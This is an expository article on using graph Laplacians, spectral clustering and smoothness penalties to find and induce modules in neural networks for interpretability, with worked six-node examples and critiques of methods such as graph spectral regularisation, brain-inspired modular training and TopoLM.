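# Graph Signal Processing and Spectral Clustering in Neural Network Interpretability

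## Graphs, signals and the Laplacian

Graph signal processing is the study of data on a network. A graph is a set of nodes with edges between them, and a graph signal assigns one number (or one vector) to each node. Dong, Thanou and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Signal Processing for Machine Learning*, give examples such as temperatures in a set of regions, with edges between nearby regions; congestion at road junctions, with the roads as edges; and people's political views, with friendships as edges. Leus, Marques and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Signal Processing*, say the name was about ten years old when they wrote, though much of the mathematics is older.

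Spectral clustering sorts the nodes of a graph into groups. Like graph signal processing, it uses the eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian.

Some researchers use these tools in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal representations and computations produce its behaviour. They treat parts of a network as nodes, draw edges between parts that seem related, and then either smooth activity over the graph or divide the graph into groups. Whether such a group can be interpreted as a part of the network with its own function depends on what the nodes are, how the researcher drew the edges, and what the mathematics does to any graph, however well or badly constructed.

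### The parts of a neural network

A neuron in an artificial network takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. The output is the neuron's activation, which varies with the input. Training adjusts the weights. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the output of earlier layers as its input.

Most language models are transformers, which alternate layers of ordinary neurons, called multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, with layers of attention heads. An attention head moves information between tokens, the words or word pieces of a text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes one part of the head as determining which earlier tokens to draw on and another as determining what to copy from them. The head then adds the result to the residual stream, a running vector for the current token that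 every layer reads and adds to.

None of these parts is an obviously correct unit of analysis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and that whole layers are too coarse. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts overlap. To try to undo the overlap, researchers train a second model, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item, with its activation on each input, is a feature. Features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the decomposition is not unique and recommends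 treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. The choice of nodes in a graph is therefore also an assumption.

A circuit is a part of the network's computation that accounts for some output and excludes everything irrelevant to that output. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by ablation, in which they switch components off, often by setting their outputs to zero, and measure how the behaviour changes. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) looked for small circuits behind a model's next-word predictions on 16 short prompts in the style of children's stories. On 15 of them, it found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that reproduced the prediction almost fully, and the median size was 12. Removing 11 random neurons on one prompt changed the predicted word's probability by only about 0.2 per cent. Without a random control like this, researchers can't tell whether damage comes from removing the circuit's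 particular neurons or from removing neurons in general.

Ablation can also mislead, because a small effect does not prove that a component plays no role. On some of those prompts, removing the circuit left much of the word's probability in place, which suggests redundant pathways. Hu and colleagues describe a related effect in which later components partly compensate for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies with the input.

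### From a graph to its Laplacian

Let wᵢⱼ be the weight of the edge between nodes i and j, or zero if there is no edge. The weights must be non-negative and symmetric (wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ), and they form the matrix W. The degree dᵢ of node i is the sum of the weights of its edges, and D is the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is L = D − W.

A graph of six nodes is enough to show nearly everything that follows. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle whose edges all have weight 1. Nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another. A single weak edge of weight 0.1 joins node 3 to node 4. The Laplacian is:

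```
  2     -1     -1      0      0      0
 -1      2     -1      0      0      0
 -1     -1      2.1   -0.1    0      0
  0      0     -0.1    2.1   -1     -1
  0      0      0     -1      2     -1
  0      0      0     -1     -1      2
```

Multiplying a signal x by L compares each node with its neighbours: entry i of Lx is the sum of wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ) over the neighbours j. Multiplying by x once more gives a single number for the whole graph, the Dirichlet energy or smoothness:

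x'Lx = sum over edges of wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²

This follows from expanding x'Lx as x'Dx − x'Wx. Each edge counts towards the degree of both its ends, so it contributes wᵢⱼxᵢ² + wᵢⱼxⱼ² to the first term and 2wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ to the second. The difference is wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)², the edge's weight times the squared difference between the values at its ends. The energy is small when strongly connected nodes have similar values, and zero only when the signal is constant on every connected piece of the graph.

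The signal (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) is constant on each triangle. Only the weak edge joins different values, so the energy is 0.1 × 2² = 0.4. The alternating signal (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) has the same six numbers in another order, but four of the strong edges and the weak edge now join opposite values, so the energy is 4 × 2² + 0.4 = 16.4.

A signal is smooth only with respect to a particular graph. In *The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs*, Shuman, Narang and colleagues (2012) place one signal on three graphs with the same nodes but different edges, and find energies of 0.14, 1.31 and 1.81. Similarly, if we redraw the strong triangles in the six-node example here among nodes 1, 3, 5 and nodes 2, 4, 6, with one weak link between them, the alternating signal has energy 0.4. Whether a network's activity is smooth therefore depends on both the activity and the edges.

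The normalised Laplacian corrects for the tendency of nodes with large degrees to dominate the sum. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) gives two versions, D^(−1/2) L D^(−1/2) and D⁻¹L, which have the same eigenvalues, all between 0 and 2. The symmetric version replaces each xᵢ in the energy with xᵢ/√dᵢ, so it compares values relative to the degree of the node. Conventions differ between papers, so it is worth checking which matrix a given result uses.

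### Modes and filters

An eigenvector of the Laplacian L is a signal that L only rescales, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. For an eigenvector of length one, λ is also its energy. The eigenvectors, ordered from smallest λ to largest, are called the graph Fourier modes and are used like sine waves in ordinary signal processing. Modes with small eigenvalues vary slowly over the graph, while those with large eigenvalues change sign across many strong edges. In a connected graph, the first mode is constant, with λ = 0, and each later mode has the least energy of any unit-length signal orthogonal to all the earlier modes.

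For the two triangles, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.064, 3, 3, 3 and 3.14. The large gap after 0.064 reflects the graph's layout of two triangles joined by a weak edge. The mode at 0.064 is roughly (0.42, 0.42, 0.39, −0.39, −0.42, −0.42), which is almost flat on each triangle and jumps at the weak edge. The modes at 3 and above vary inside the triangles. One of them, before scaling, is (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

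The second-smallest eigenvalue is the Fiedler value, and its eigenvector is the Fiedler vector. Deleting the weak edge would split the graph into two pieces and reduce the Fiedler value to zero, because the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate pieces. A value of 0.064 indicates that the graph is nearly disconnected, and the signs of the Fiedler vector's entries show where it would split.

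Any signal is a weighted sum of the modes, and the list of those weights is its graph Fourier transform. The block signal (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) has 99.9 per cent of its squared length in the Fiedler vector. The alternating signal has about 10 per cent there and the rest in modes with eigenvalues of 3 and above. The weights depend on the signal, while the eigenvalues depend only on the graph. *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) makes this distinction for language models, where a measure built only from the Laplacian's eigenvalues contains no information about how smooth the hidden states are on the graph.

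Low-pass filtering keeps the slow modes and shrinks the fast ones. Suppose y is a noisy signal and there is reason to think that the clean signal was smooth. A standard way to estimate it is to choose the f that minimises

‖f − y‖² + γ f'Lf

where γ sets how much smoothness counts against fidelity to the data. Setting the derivative to zero gives f = (I + γL)⁻¹y. In terms of modes, the filter multiplies the component at eigenvalue λ by 1/(1 + γλ). With γ = 1 on the two triangles, the Fiedler component keeps 94 per cent of its size and the components at λ = 3 keep 25 per cent. The penalty γ f'Lf is the mathematical form of a smoothness prior, the assumption that neighbouring nodes should have similar values, and the same expression can go into the training objective of a neural network.

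The filter works well if the assumption is true, but the output alone doesn't show whether it is. With γ = 10, the filter turns the alternating signal into about (0.22, 0.16, 0.21, −0.21, −0.16, −0.22), which is positive on the first triangle and negative on the second. This block pattern was faintly present in the input, where the values average one third on the first triangle and minus one third on the second, but the filter has removed nearly everything else. Smoothing can make noise look organised in the same way.

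### Cutting a graph into groups

The weight of a cut is the total weight of the edges that cross between groups. Minimising it directly tends to give useless answers, because the cheapest cut is often the one that splits off a single poorly connected node. The normalised cut fixes this by dividing by the size of each group. Write W(A, B) for the edge weight between groups A and B, and vol(A) for the sum of the degrees in A. For two groups,

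Ncut = W(A, B)/vol(A) + W(A, B)/vol(B)

and for more groups there is one such term for each, with the weight that leaves the group on top. Cutting the two triangles apart at the weak edge severs a weight of 0.1, and each triangle has volume 6.1, so the normalised cut is 0.1/6.1 + 0.1/6.1, or about 0.033. Splitting off node 1 alone gives 1.20. Splitting the odd-numbered nodes from the even-numbered ones gives 1.34.

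Von Luxburg interprets the normalised cut using a random walk, in which a walker steps along edges with probability proportional to their weight. The score is the chance that a walker in A leaves it in one step, plus the corresponding chance for B. In the example, a walker leaves its triangle on about 1.6 per cent of steps in the long run.

Finding the partition with the lowest normalised cut is computationally hard for large graphs (NP-hard, in the technical term). Eigenvectors help because a partition can be written as a signal. Give every node in A the value √(vol(B)/vol(A)) and every node in B the value −√(vol(A)/vol(B)). For the two triangles, which have equal volumes, this is just the block signal of ones and minus ones. A few lines of algebra show that for any such signal f

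f'Lf = vol(V) × Ncut

where vol(V) is the volume of the whole graph. Here that reads 0.4 = 12.2 × 0.033. The signal also satisfies two side conditions: its degree-weighted sum is zero, and f'Df = vol(V). So the search for the best cut is a search for the signal of least energy among those that meet the side conditions and take only two values.

The problem is hard because f can take only two values. The relaxation lets f take any real values, and the minimiser is then the second eigenvector of D⁻¹L, which standard software computes quickly. Because the relaxation allows more signals, its minimum cannot be higher than that of the original problem. In the example, the relaxed minimum is 0.031, the second eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian, while the normalised cut is 0.033. For k groups, the same reasoning leads to the first k eigenvectors.

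What remains is to turn real numbers back into groups. The steps of normalised spectral clustering are:

1. Choose the number of groups k, and build W, D and L.
2. Compute the k eigenvectors of D⁻¹L with the smallest eigenvalues.
3. Give each node k coordinates, namely its entries in those eigenvectors.
4. Run k-means on the resulting points. This algorithm alternates between assigning each point to the nearest of k centres and moving each centre to the mean of its points.

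With k = 2, the first coordinate is the same for all six nodes and the second is positive on one triangle and negative on the other, so k-means can easily separate the two triangles. *Learning in Function Spaces* (2026) treats the whole procedure as estimating functions that are smooth over the similarity graph. Seen this way, filtering and clustering both depend on smoothness, because a good cluster assignment is a very smooth signal with only a few distinct values.

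In general, the rounded answer is not guaranteed to be near the best cut. Von Luxburg cites a counterexample for the plain Laplacian, a family of ladder-shaped graphs with some of the rungs missing. The best balanced cut goes across the ladder and severs two edges, but spectral clustering cuts lengthwise and severs a number of edges that grows with the graph. She says the method is popular mainly because it reduces to a simple linear algebra problem, not because its solutions are especially good.

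A low normalised cut also leaves open how low a cut one should have expected. The modularity score Q, which Newman (2006), in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, uses to find groups, builds an expectation in. It is the share of edge weight that falls inside groups, minus the share one would expect if edges fell at random while each node kept its degree. That random graph is a null model: it keeps a chosen property of the original (the degrees) and lacks the structure under test. If m is the total edge weight of the graph,

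Q = sum over groups of [weight inside the group/m − (volume of the group/2m)²]

Newman's earlier *Analysis of weighted networks* (2004) shows that the formula for simple edges also works for weighted ones. The two triangles contain 6 of the 6.1 total weight, or 98 per cent. Random placement would put 50 per cent inside the groups, so Q is about 0.48. The odd–even split has a Q of about −0.17, which is worse than chance.

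Newman distinguishes two similar tasks. An engineer who divides jobs among a known number of processors needs the best available division, even if no good one exists. A scientist who looks for communities in a network wants to know whether there are any, and "none" is a legitimate answer. Newman's algorithm, which uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from Q, can leave a graph undivided, whereas spectral clustering with a preset k returns k groups from any graph with at least k nodes. Interpretability researchers commonly preset k.

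### Where the edges come from

A road map gives the edges of its graph directly. In many other applications, as Leus and colleagues note, the graph is implicit and the analyst has to infer the links from data. Neural networks fall between these cases because the weights between neurons in adjacent layers are real connections, but the architecture doesn't specify how strongly to link two attention heads or two SAE features.

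In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) use a graph that closely follows the network's architecture. Each node is a neuron, and the edge between two neurons in adjacent layers has a weight equal to the absolute value of the network weight that connects them. They use no data and leave out the biases (the constants that each neuron adds to its weighted sum).

Edges can also be based on co-activation, the tendency of two units to be active on the same inputs. It can be measured by counting shared inputs or computing a correlation. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) uses a more elaborate measure. It records how sharply each head focuses on a single token, marks the head as "on" for inputs where this exceeds the head's own median and "off" otherwise, and fits a model that predicts each head's state from the states of all the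 others. The fitted coefficients are the couplings between heads. Unlike a simple correlation, a coupling measures the association between two heads with the others held fixed. Xu then clusters the heads using the absolute values of the couplings.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares neurons by what they do rather than by when they are active. For each MLP neuron in a circuit, it uses gradients (the rates at which one quantity changes with another) to estimate how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate output. Two neurons get a heavy edge if they are similar in both sets of estimates. The method sets negative similarities to zero so that neurons with opposing effects on the output do not end up in one group.

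| Edge weight | What it measures | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute weights (Filan and colleagues) | Strength of the direct connection | Sign, direction, biases, and which inputs the network meets |
| Correlations or fitted couplings (Xu) | Linked variation in activity | Direction of influence; sign, if the analyst takes absolute values |
| Co-occurrence counts | How often two units are active together | Size of the activations, direction, and any shared cause |
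| Gradient-based attribution (Arora and colleagues) | Similar sources and similar effects on the output | Negative similarities, and effects that a local linear approximation misses |
| Attention weights | How much one token draws on another | Direction, once the matrix is symmetric; what information moved |

Much of this loss follows from the mathematics of the Laplacian. A negative weight would make an edge's contribution to x'Lx negative, so disagreement between its endpoints would lower the energy, and the eigenvalues would no longer be guaranteed to be non-negative. A symmetric matrix also cannot represent a one-way edge. This discards information about attention, because a token in a language model draws on earlier tokens and never on later ones. Even with its direction intact, an attention weight shows where information may flow but not what that information is, as Sawant and Krejčí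 observe.

How a graph handles sign can reverse the meaning of an edge. Two heads that always do the opposite of each other can be close neighbours under Xu's absolute couplings, whereas two neurons with opposite effects have no edge under the clamped similarities in *ADAG*. Both choices are defensible, and opposing units may well belong to one mechanism. But on a graph built from absolute values, close neighbours may have opposite activity, which the Dirichlet energy measures as roughness.

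### From groups to modules

The word "module" has two meanings that are easy to run together. A structural module is a group of units with dense connections to each other and weak connections to the rest. A functional module is a group of units, or a subspace of their activity, whose removal impairs one computation and spares others. Spectral clustering can only ever deliver a structural module, because edges are all it has to work with. To get from there to a functional one, a researcher who smooths or cuts a graph of network parts relies on four premises:

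1. The graph's edges track function: units with a heavy edge between them take part in the same computation.
2. Function varies smoothly over the graph, so that neighbours have similar roles and abrupt changes are rare.
3. Weakly connected groups are modules: if little edge weight leaves a group, the group performs a computation of its own.
4. The method did not itself create the pattern.

The argument is attractive because, as Filan and colleagues point out, an analyst can inspect each module of a modular system separately and then combine the results, which would make a large network far easier to understand. Biologists have considered the same inference. Newman remarks that tightly knit groups in a metabolic network could be evidence that different groups perform different functions somewhat independently.

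Whether edges reflect what the units do depends on the entries in the last column of the table, and different similarity measures can group the same units differently. A large weight between two neurons may hardly matter if the first neuron is almost never active on real inputs. Two features may be active together because the same kind of text activates both.

If the edges come from co-activation, activity will tend to be smooth over the graph because of how the graph was built, so low energy adds little evidence. The test is stronger when the edges and the signal come from separate sources, such as edges from the weights and a signal from ablation effects. Adding a smoothness prior in training does not test for smoothness at all, because the prior makes neighbours alike whether or not the task requires it.

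Xu mainly criticizes the step from weak connection to separate function. He lists three situations that would produce the same cluster of co-active heads. The heads may jointly carry out a function, so that removing them does substantial damage. They may share an upstream driver, such as a common input, and contribute little or nothing that other heads do not also supply. Or they may all add a similar bias that the rest of the network cancels, in which case removing them might improve the output. If the six nodes in the example were attention heads, the two triangles, the Fiedler value of 0.064 and the Q of 0.48 would be identical in all three cases. To distinguish them, Xu proposes ablating the cluster and comparing the damage with that from ablating matched random controls, which are random groups of heads of the same size, usually from the same layer.

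The last premise concerns the method. A preset k guarantees k groups, and a filter with a large γ guarantees a smooth output, whatever the input. The natural check is to run a null model through the same pipeline. Filan and colleagues shuffle the weights within each layer of a trained network, cluster the shuffled copies, and test whether the real network has a lower normalised cut. The answer depends on what the shuffle preserves. A network can have a lower cut than copies that keep only the distribution of weights in each layer, but not a lower cut than copies that also keep the degree of every neuron. In that case, the degrees would be enough to explain the groups.

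## Training a layer so that neighbouring neurons respond alike

The neurons in an ordinary neural network layer have no spatial arrangement. Neuron 12 is no closer to neuron 13 than to neuron 50, because each connects to every neuron in the layers before and after. In the cerebral cortex, neighbouring cells tend to respond to similar things. For example, one patch of tissue responds mainly to faces. Several groups have tried to give artificial networks a similar layout by training them with a smoothness prior, hoping that people could then read a layer like a map.

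### Graph Spectral Regularization

The most direct version uses the Dirichlet energy itself. Tong, van Dijk and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Neuron Structuring with Graph Spectral Regularization*, a paper they first posted in 2018, treat the neurons of one layer as the nodes of a graph and their activations on an input as the signal z. They train the network to minimise

task loss + α z'Lz

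where α sets the strength of the penalty. The task loss is the classification error or, for an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input), the reconstruction error.

The derivative of the penalty z'Lz is 2Lz, which depends on the differences between each neuron's activation and those of its neighbours. The penalty therefore changes the weights in this layer and earlier ones to bring neighbouring activations closer together. It adds about one matrix-vector multiplication, and a training step took 266 milliseconds with the penalty and 233 without.

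The paper's formula equates z'Lz with the sum of Wᵢⱼ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖, omitting the square. This is almost certainly a slip, since z'Lz always gives squared differences, but the two penalties behave differently. Suppose the activation rises by 2 along a chain of ten edges of weight 1. The unsquared penalty is 2 whether the rise happens at one edge or in ten equal steps. The squared penalty is 4 for the single jump and 0.4 for the ten steps, so it favours gradual change and tends to blur the borders between groups.

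In the simplest experiments, the graph is fixed in advance. Tong and colleagues arranged 64 neurons in an 8 × 8 grid, inside a network that classifies MNIST handwritten digits. They could then treat the grid as a small image and follow it with three convolutional layers, which slide small filters over their input. After training, the average activation for each digit except 4 was concentrated in its own region of the grid. A 9 that the network misread as a 7 strongly activated the region for 7. Tong and colleagues compare the grid to a brain map.

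Tong and colleagues also applied the penalty to a capsule network, which represents each digit class by a vector (a capsule) instead of a single number. Each capsule had 16 components, and training normally gives them a different order in every capsule. They joined the ten capsules' first components in one fully connected graph, their second components in another, and so on. On a fully connected graph with equal weights, the energy is proportional to the variance of the ten values, so the penalty makes corresponding components alike. With the penalty, a single component controlled line thickness for all ten digits, whereas without it, changing the same component affected each digit differently.

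In another test, the data consisted of three large clusters, each with two subclusters, and the layer had six neurons joined in three pairs. Each pair learned to detect one large cluster, and each neuron in the pair detected one subcluster. Neither an ordinary autoencoder nor a β-VAE, a type of autoencoder meant to separate the factors behind the data, showed this hierarchy clearly. But the graph already had the same structure as the data, so the experiment shows that a suitable graph helps. It doesn't show that the method can discover the hierarchy.

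The second version of the method learns its graph. It first trains the network with α = 0. Then it alternates between building a graph from the neurons' co-activations and training for a while with the penalty on that graph. To compare two neurons, it takes their activations over many data points as vectors zᵢ and zⱼ and computes an adaptive Gaussian kernel:

K(zᵢ, zⱼ) = ½ exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²/σᵢ²) + ½ exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²/σⱼ²)

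The bandwidth σᵢ is the distance from neuron i to its k-th nearest neighbour. This adjusts for the scale of the activations, which varies between networks. It also gives every neuron an edge weight of at least ½e⁻¹, or about 0.18, to each of its k nearest neighbours, however different they are. The penalty then brings those neighbours closer together, which can increase their edge weights in the next graph, so a learned graph can reinforce its own edges. Tong and colleagues describe the reconstruction error as a repulsive force that stops the graph from collapsing.

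The best evidence for the learned graph comes from generated data with a known answer. The data for each n were all n-digit binary numbers with added noise, so the graph was expected to have n separate pieces, one for each independent digit. Over 50 trials, the learned graph had the right number of pieces. This is a success, although independent binary digits are an easy case. A Gaussian kernel also never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the number of pieces depends on the cut-off for what counts as an edge. It would be useful to know how many pieces the graph had after the initial training, before any smoothing.

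Two biological datasets had less tidy structure. The first contained protein measurements from developing T cells, immune cells that split into two lineages. The learned graph was a single connected piece, and activity moved across it as cells developed along the CD8+ lineage. Cells of the other lineage looked like a mixture of CD8+ and immature cells, so the graph showed the branching much less clearly than the progression. The second dataset contained measurements of more than 8,000 genes in over 4,000 cells from the developing mouse cortex. A layer of 20 neurons formed six groups, which the authors matched to cell types using known marker genes. The largest group followed the development of young cells into mature neurons, a progression that an ordinary autoencoder did not show.

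The marker genes provide an outside check on the groups, which a picture of the grid does not. They confirm only that the groups reflect cell types in the data. None of the experiments removed a group of neurons and measured what the network could no longer do, so they don't show that the groups are functional modules.

The penalty did not reduce accuracy on MNIST. Over ten runs, the average test accuracy was 98.0 per cent with graph regularization, 97.5 with no penalty, 97.4 with an L1 penalty (on absolute values) and 98.0 with an L2 penalty (on squares). The corresponding training accuracies were 99.3, 99.1, 98.9 and 98.3 per cent. The spread between runs was 0.2 to 0.4 points, so the advantage over no penalty is small. Tong and colleagues chose the penalty strength α by cross-validation, which selects the value that gives the best accuracy. The clearest map may need a higher α, which they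 note reduces what the model can represent.

### What a neuron's place on the grid means

A layer computes h = σ(W₁x + b₁), where σ applies the same nonlinear function to every neuron, and the next layer computes W₂h. A permutation matrix P reorders the entries of a vector, and its transpose P' restores the original order. Replacing W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂P' changes the activations to Ph, but the next layer still computes W₂P'Ph = W₂h. A layer of 64 neurons therefore has 64! (about 10⁸⁹) orderings that compute the same function. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) point out in *Seeing is Believing* that the training loss and the most popular regularisers have the same value for all of them.

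The Laplacian penalty depends on each neuron's position in the graph. On the two-triangle graph of the previous section, the alternating signal (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) has an energy of 16.4. Swapping neurons 2 and 5, along with their weights, changes the signal to (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) and lowers the energy to 0.4 without changing the network's output.

Training could thus reach a low energy either by reordering much the same neurons or by making the neurons more alike. Reordering adds nothing to the computation, though it may make it easier to see. Tong and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they describe the method at low strength as "rearranging the activations". In a dense layer followed by another dense layer, only the penalty determines a neuron's place on the grid, so it would be a mistake to interpret that place as something the task required.

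In the MNIST experiment, the classification loss itself depends on how the neurons are laid out. A 3 × 3 convolution combines each position with the eight around it, and the pooling that Tong and colleagues added keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, so reordering the neurons changes the output. The convolutions might therefore produce local digit regions even with α = 0. Without a run at that setting, we can't say how much of the map is due to the graph penalty.

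The energy also depends on scale. If we multiply every activation in the layer by 0.1 and the next layer's incoming weights by 10, the network computes the same function but the penalty falls by 99 per cent. With ReLU neurons, which output either their weighted sum or zero, shrinking the layer's weights and biases is enough to scale the activations this way. Dividing the energy by z'z would correct for scale, but adding one large constant to every neuron would still make the ratio small. A better measure first standardises each neuron to mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. The average of (zᵢ − zⱼ)² is then 2(1 − rᵢⱼ), where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the two neurons, so smoothness in this sense means that strongly connected neurons have highly correlated activity.

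A fair comparison would train the same network without the penalty and then sort its neurons onto the grid. Finding the best ordering is computationally hard, but repeatedly making swaps that lower the standardised energy would give a reasonable one. If the sorted layer's digit regions were as compact as the regularised layer's, the penalty would have done little more than arrange the neurons. Any remaining difference would measure how much the penalty had changed the neurons themselves. Tong and colleagues instead compare their grid with an unregularised layer in arbitrary order, which almost any sorting would improve.

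Arranging a network's features on a grid after training can be enough to produce category-selective regions. Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, fitted a self-organising map to the features of a pre-trained image network. Such a map is a grid of units, each with a reference vector. For every data point, the algorithm moves the closest unit's vector and those of its grid neighbours towards the point. The resulting map had regions selective for faces and for scenes, and a large-scale division by animacy and real-world size. A region on a smooth map need not have a separate function, and Doshi and Konkle present the result as support for the idea that such regions in the brain reflect a smooth mapping of one shared space of representations rather than separate modules.

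The permutation argument does not apply to the Laplacian penalty in *Laplacian Networks* (Lassance, Gripon and Ortega, 2018), because the nodes of its graph are training examples, not neurons. At each layer, the method connects examples with similar activations and measures the energy of each class's label signal, which is 1 for examples in that class and 0 for the rest. It penalises changes in that energy from one layer to the next, so that the distances between classes do not change abruptly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this slightly lowered accuracy on clean images and improved it on noisy ones. Reordering the neurons leaves the usual similarities between examples unchanged, so the graph contains no information about how neurons are arranged or grouped.

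### Penalising long connections

Liu and colleagues use the permutation symmetry as the starting point for another method, brain-inspired modular training. A long nerve fibre costs a brain energy and space, so they give every artificial neuron a position and charge for the length of its connections:

loss = prediction loss + λ × sum over weights of (length × |weight|)

Neurons of one layer lie evenly spaced along a line, and the length of a connection is the fixed distance between layers plus A times the sideways distance. With A = 0, the penalty on connections is an ordinary L1 penalty. A larger A penalizes sideways connections more, so neurons that exchange information end up close together. The biases receive a similar penalty.

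Gradient descent can get stuck with a few long connections. About every 200 steps, the method therefore takes the neurons with the largest total weights and swaps each with whichever neuron in its layer reduces the connection cost most. Unlike the penalty, which changes the weights, a swap within a hidden layer only reorders the neurons, so by the argument above it doesn't affect the function.

In one test, a network had to compute two formulas, one using x₂ and x₄ and the other using x₁ and x₃. The trained network split into two parallel parts, one for each formula. If no weight connects the parts, neither can affect the other's output, so we can infer from the structure that the network computes the formulas separately. This inference is weaker when small weights remain between the parts. Liu and colleagues note that their diagrams include every weight, but the thinnest lines are invisible.

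Their experiment on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 59) is harder to interpret. The network formed three parallel modules. Removing one reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to 15, 29 or 34 per cent, depending on the module, and the researchers suggest a mechanism like majority voting. These results show that each module matters, but they can't show that each has a distinct function, because there was only one task to impair and the researchers didn't compare the drops with the effect of removing random neurons. The exact structure also depends on chance. Adding noise of about one millionth to the initial weights visibly changed the connections between the second layer and the output, although the modules stayed mostly in place.

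The networks in these experiments are very small, and they can lose more precision than the accuracy figures suggest. On one formula, the error rose about elevenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013, though it was still low. Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method will work on larger problems.

Achterberg and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) reports that these spatially embedded networks became clustered and energy-efficient when they learned a one-step inference task under a penalty on connection length. Units with similar functions ended up near each other. The units also had mixed selectivity, meaning that each responded to several task variables, so spatial clusters can form without each unit specialising in one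 role.

A 2026 follow-up, *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, reports that only spatially embedded networks predicted brain activity recorded by fMRI, a scan that tracks blood flow. The prediction depended on the true arrangement of brain regions, and a general tendency for nearby units to be alike was not enough. An artificial grid usually has no true arrangement to use in such a control.

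Soligo and colleagues go furthest towards testing what the resulting groups do. They use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, to train small networks to move through grid worlds while avoiding obstacles or looking for a key. Their penalty uses the logarithm of 1 plus a length-weighted connection strength. An L1 penalty is the same for two weights of size x as for one of size 2x, whereas the logarithmic penalty is larger for the two weights and so favours fewer connections. They also relocate neurons during training, as Liu and colleagues do.

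The method for finding groups starts with the Louvain algorithm, which moves nodes between groups to increase the modularity score Q and does not need a preset number of groups. The algorithm runs separately on a graph of weights and a graph of correlations between activations. The method then merges neighbouring groups in the weight partition as long as this raises the sum of two scores: the share of a group's weight that stays inside it, and the agreement between the weight partition and the correlation partition. Combining two sources of edges improves on using either alone. But because the merging step selects partly for agreement, the final agreement is not independent evidence that structure corresponds to function.

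The independent evidence comes from interventions in which Soligo and colleagues disabled a group by replacing all its parameters with −50, then counted the agent's actions over 10,000 episodes. In a three-dimensional world, disabling one group reduced forward and backward moves by 83 per cent. In the key task, disabling another reduced up and down moves by 95 per cent. With a weaker penalty on connections, the corresponding reductions were 91 per cent for up and down moves and only 42 per cent for left and right moves.

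Part of this may follow from the intervention, because large negative parameters can suppress moves along an axis whatever the hidden neurons compute if the group includes that axis's output units. Two other results are more informative. In the obstacle worlds, disabling a group did not raise the share of actions that ended in failure, so the remaining groups could still steer. In the key task, reversing the signs of a group's parameters changed the ratio of successes to failures for up and down moves from 37:1 to 1:103, so the group evidently carried information about which way to go. A comparison with random groups of the same size would strengthen the case. The tasks are also simple, with nearly independent axes, and penalties that separate weights do not always separate functions.

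### Topographic vision and language models

Topographic networks, built mostly to explain the layout of real brains, arrange units on a simulated sheet of cortex. Many penalise dissimilar activity among neighbours as a stand-in for wiring length. In 2024, Margalit, Lee and colleagues trained an image network to make nearby units more correlated than distant ones (*A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*). An early layer developed smooth maps of preferred edge orientation, and a later one developed patches selective for categories such as faces. The patches were similar in number and size to those in human visual cortex.

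Their controls include one close to the fair comparison described above. They fitted a self-organising map to a layer of an image network trained without a spatial penalty, then scored how much more similar orientation preferences were between nearby units than between distant ones. The map scored 0.81 to 0.86 across random seeds, making it at least as smooth as the topographic network, which scored 0.64 to 0.83. Macaque visual cortex scored 0.68, and a network with neither the penalty nor the self-organising map scored 0.28 to 0.39. A layer can therefore be arranged into a smooth map without a spatial penalty in training.

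The topographic network, which was trained with the penalty, did differ from the sorted map in other respects. Between 20 and 31 per cent of its units were sharply tuned to orientation, compared with none in the sorted map. Its pattern of category selectivity was also much closer to the human one. These differences have more than one possible cause, because the sorted maps used features from AlexNet, an older network, while the topographic model used another architecture and learned without category labels. Topographic models also fail to reproduce the action-based organisation of one region of visual cortex, according to a doctoral thesis by Cortinovis.

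Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, brought the approach to language models. Each attention and MLP layer has 784 output units on a 28 × 28 grid, and the spatial loss for a layer is

½ (1 − corr(r, d))

where r lists the correlations between pairs of units and d lists the inverses of their distances. The loss is low when nearby pairs are more correlated than distant pairs. Shrinking the activations has no effect on it, because correlations ignore scale. The authors gave each layer a different random assignment of units to positions. Without this step, the model lowered the spatial loss by copying one pattern from layer to layer, which illustrates how a network can satisfy a spatial penalty without organising each layer's own computation.

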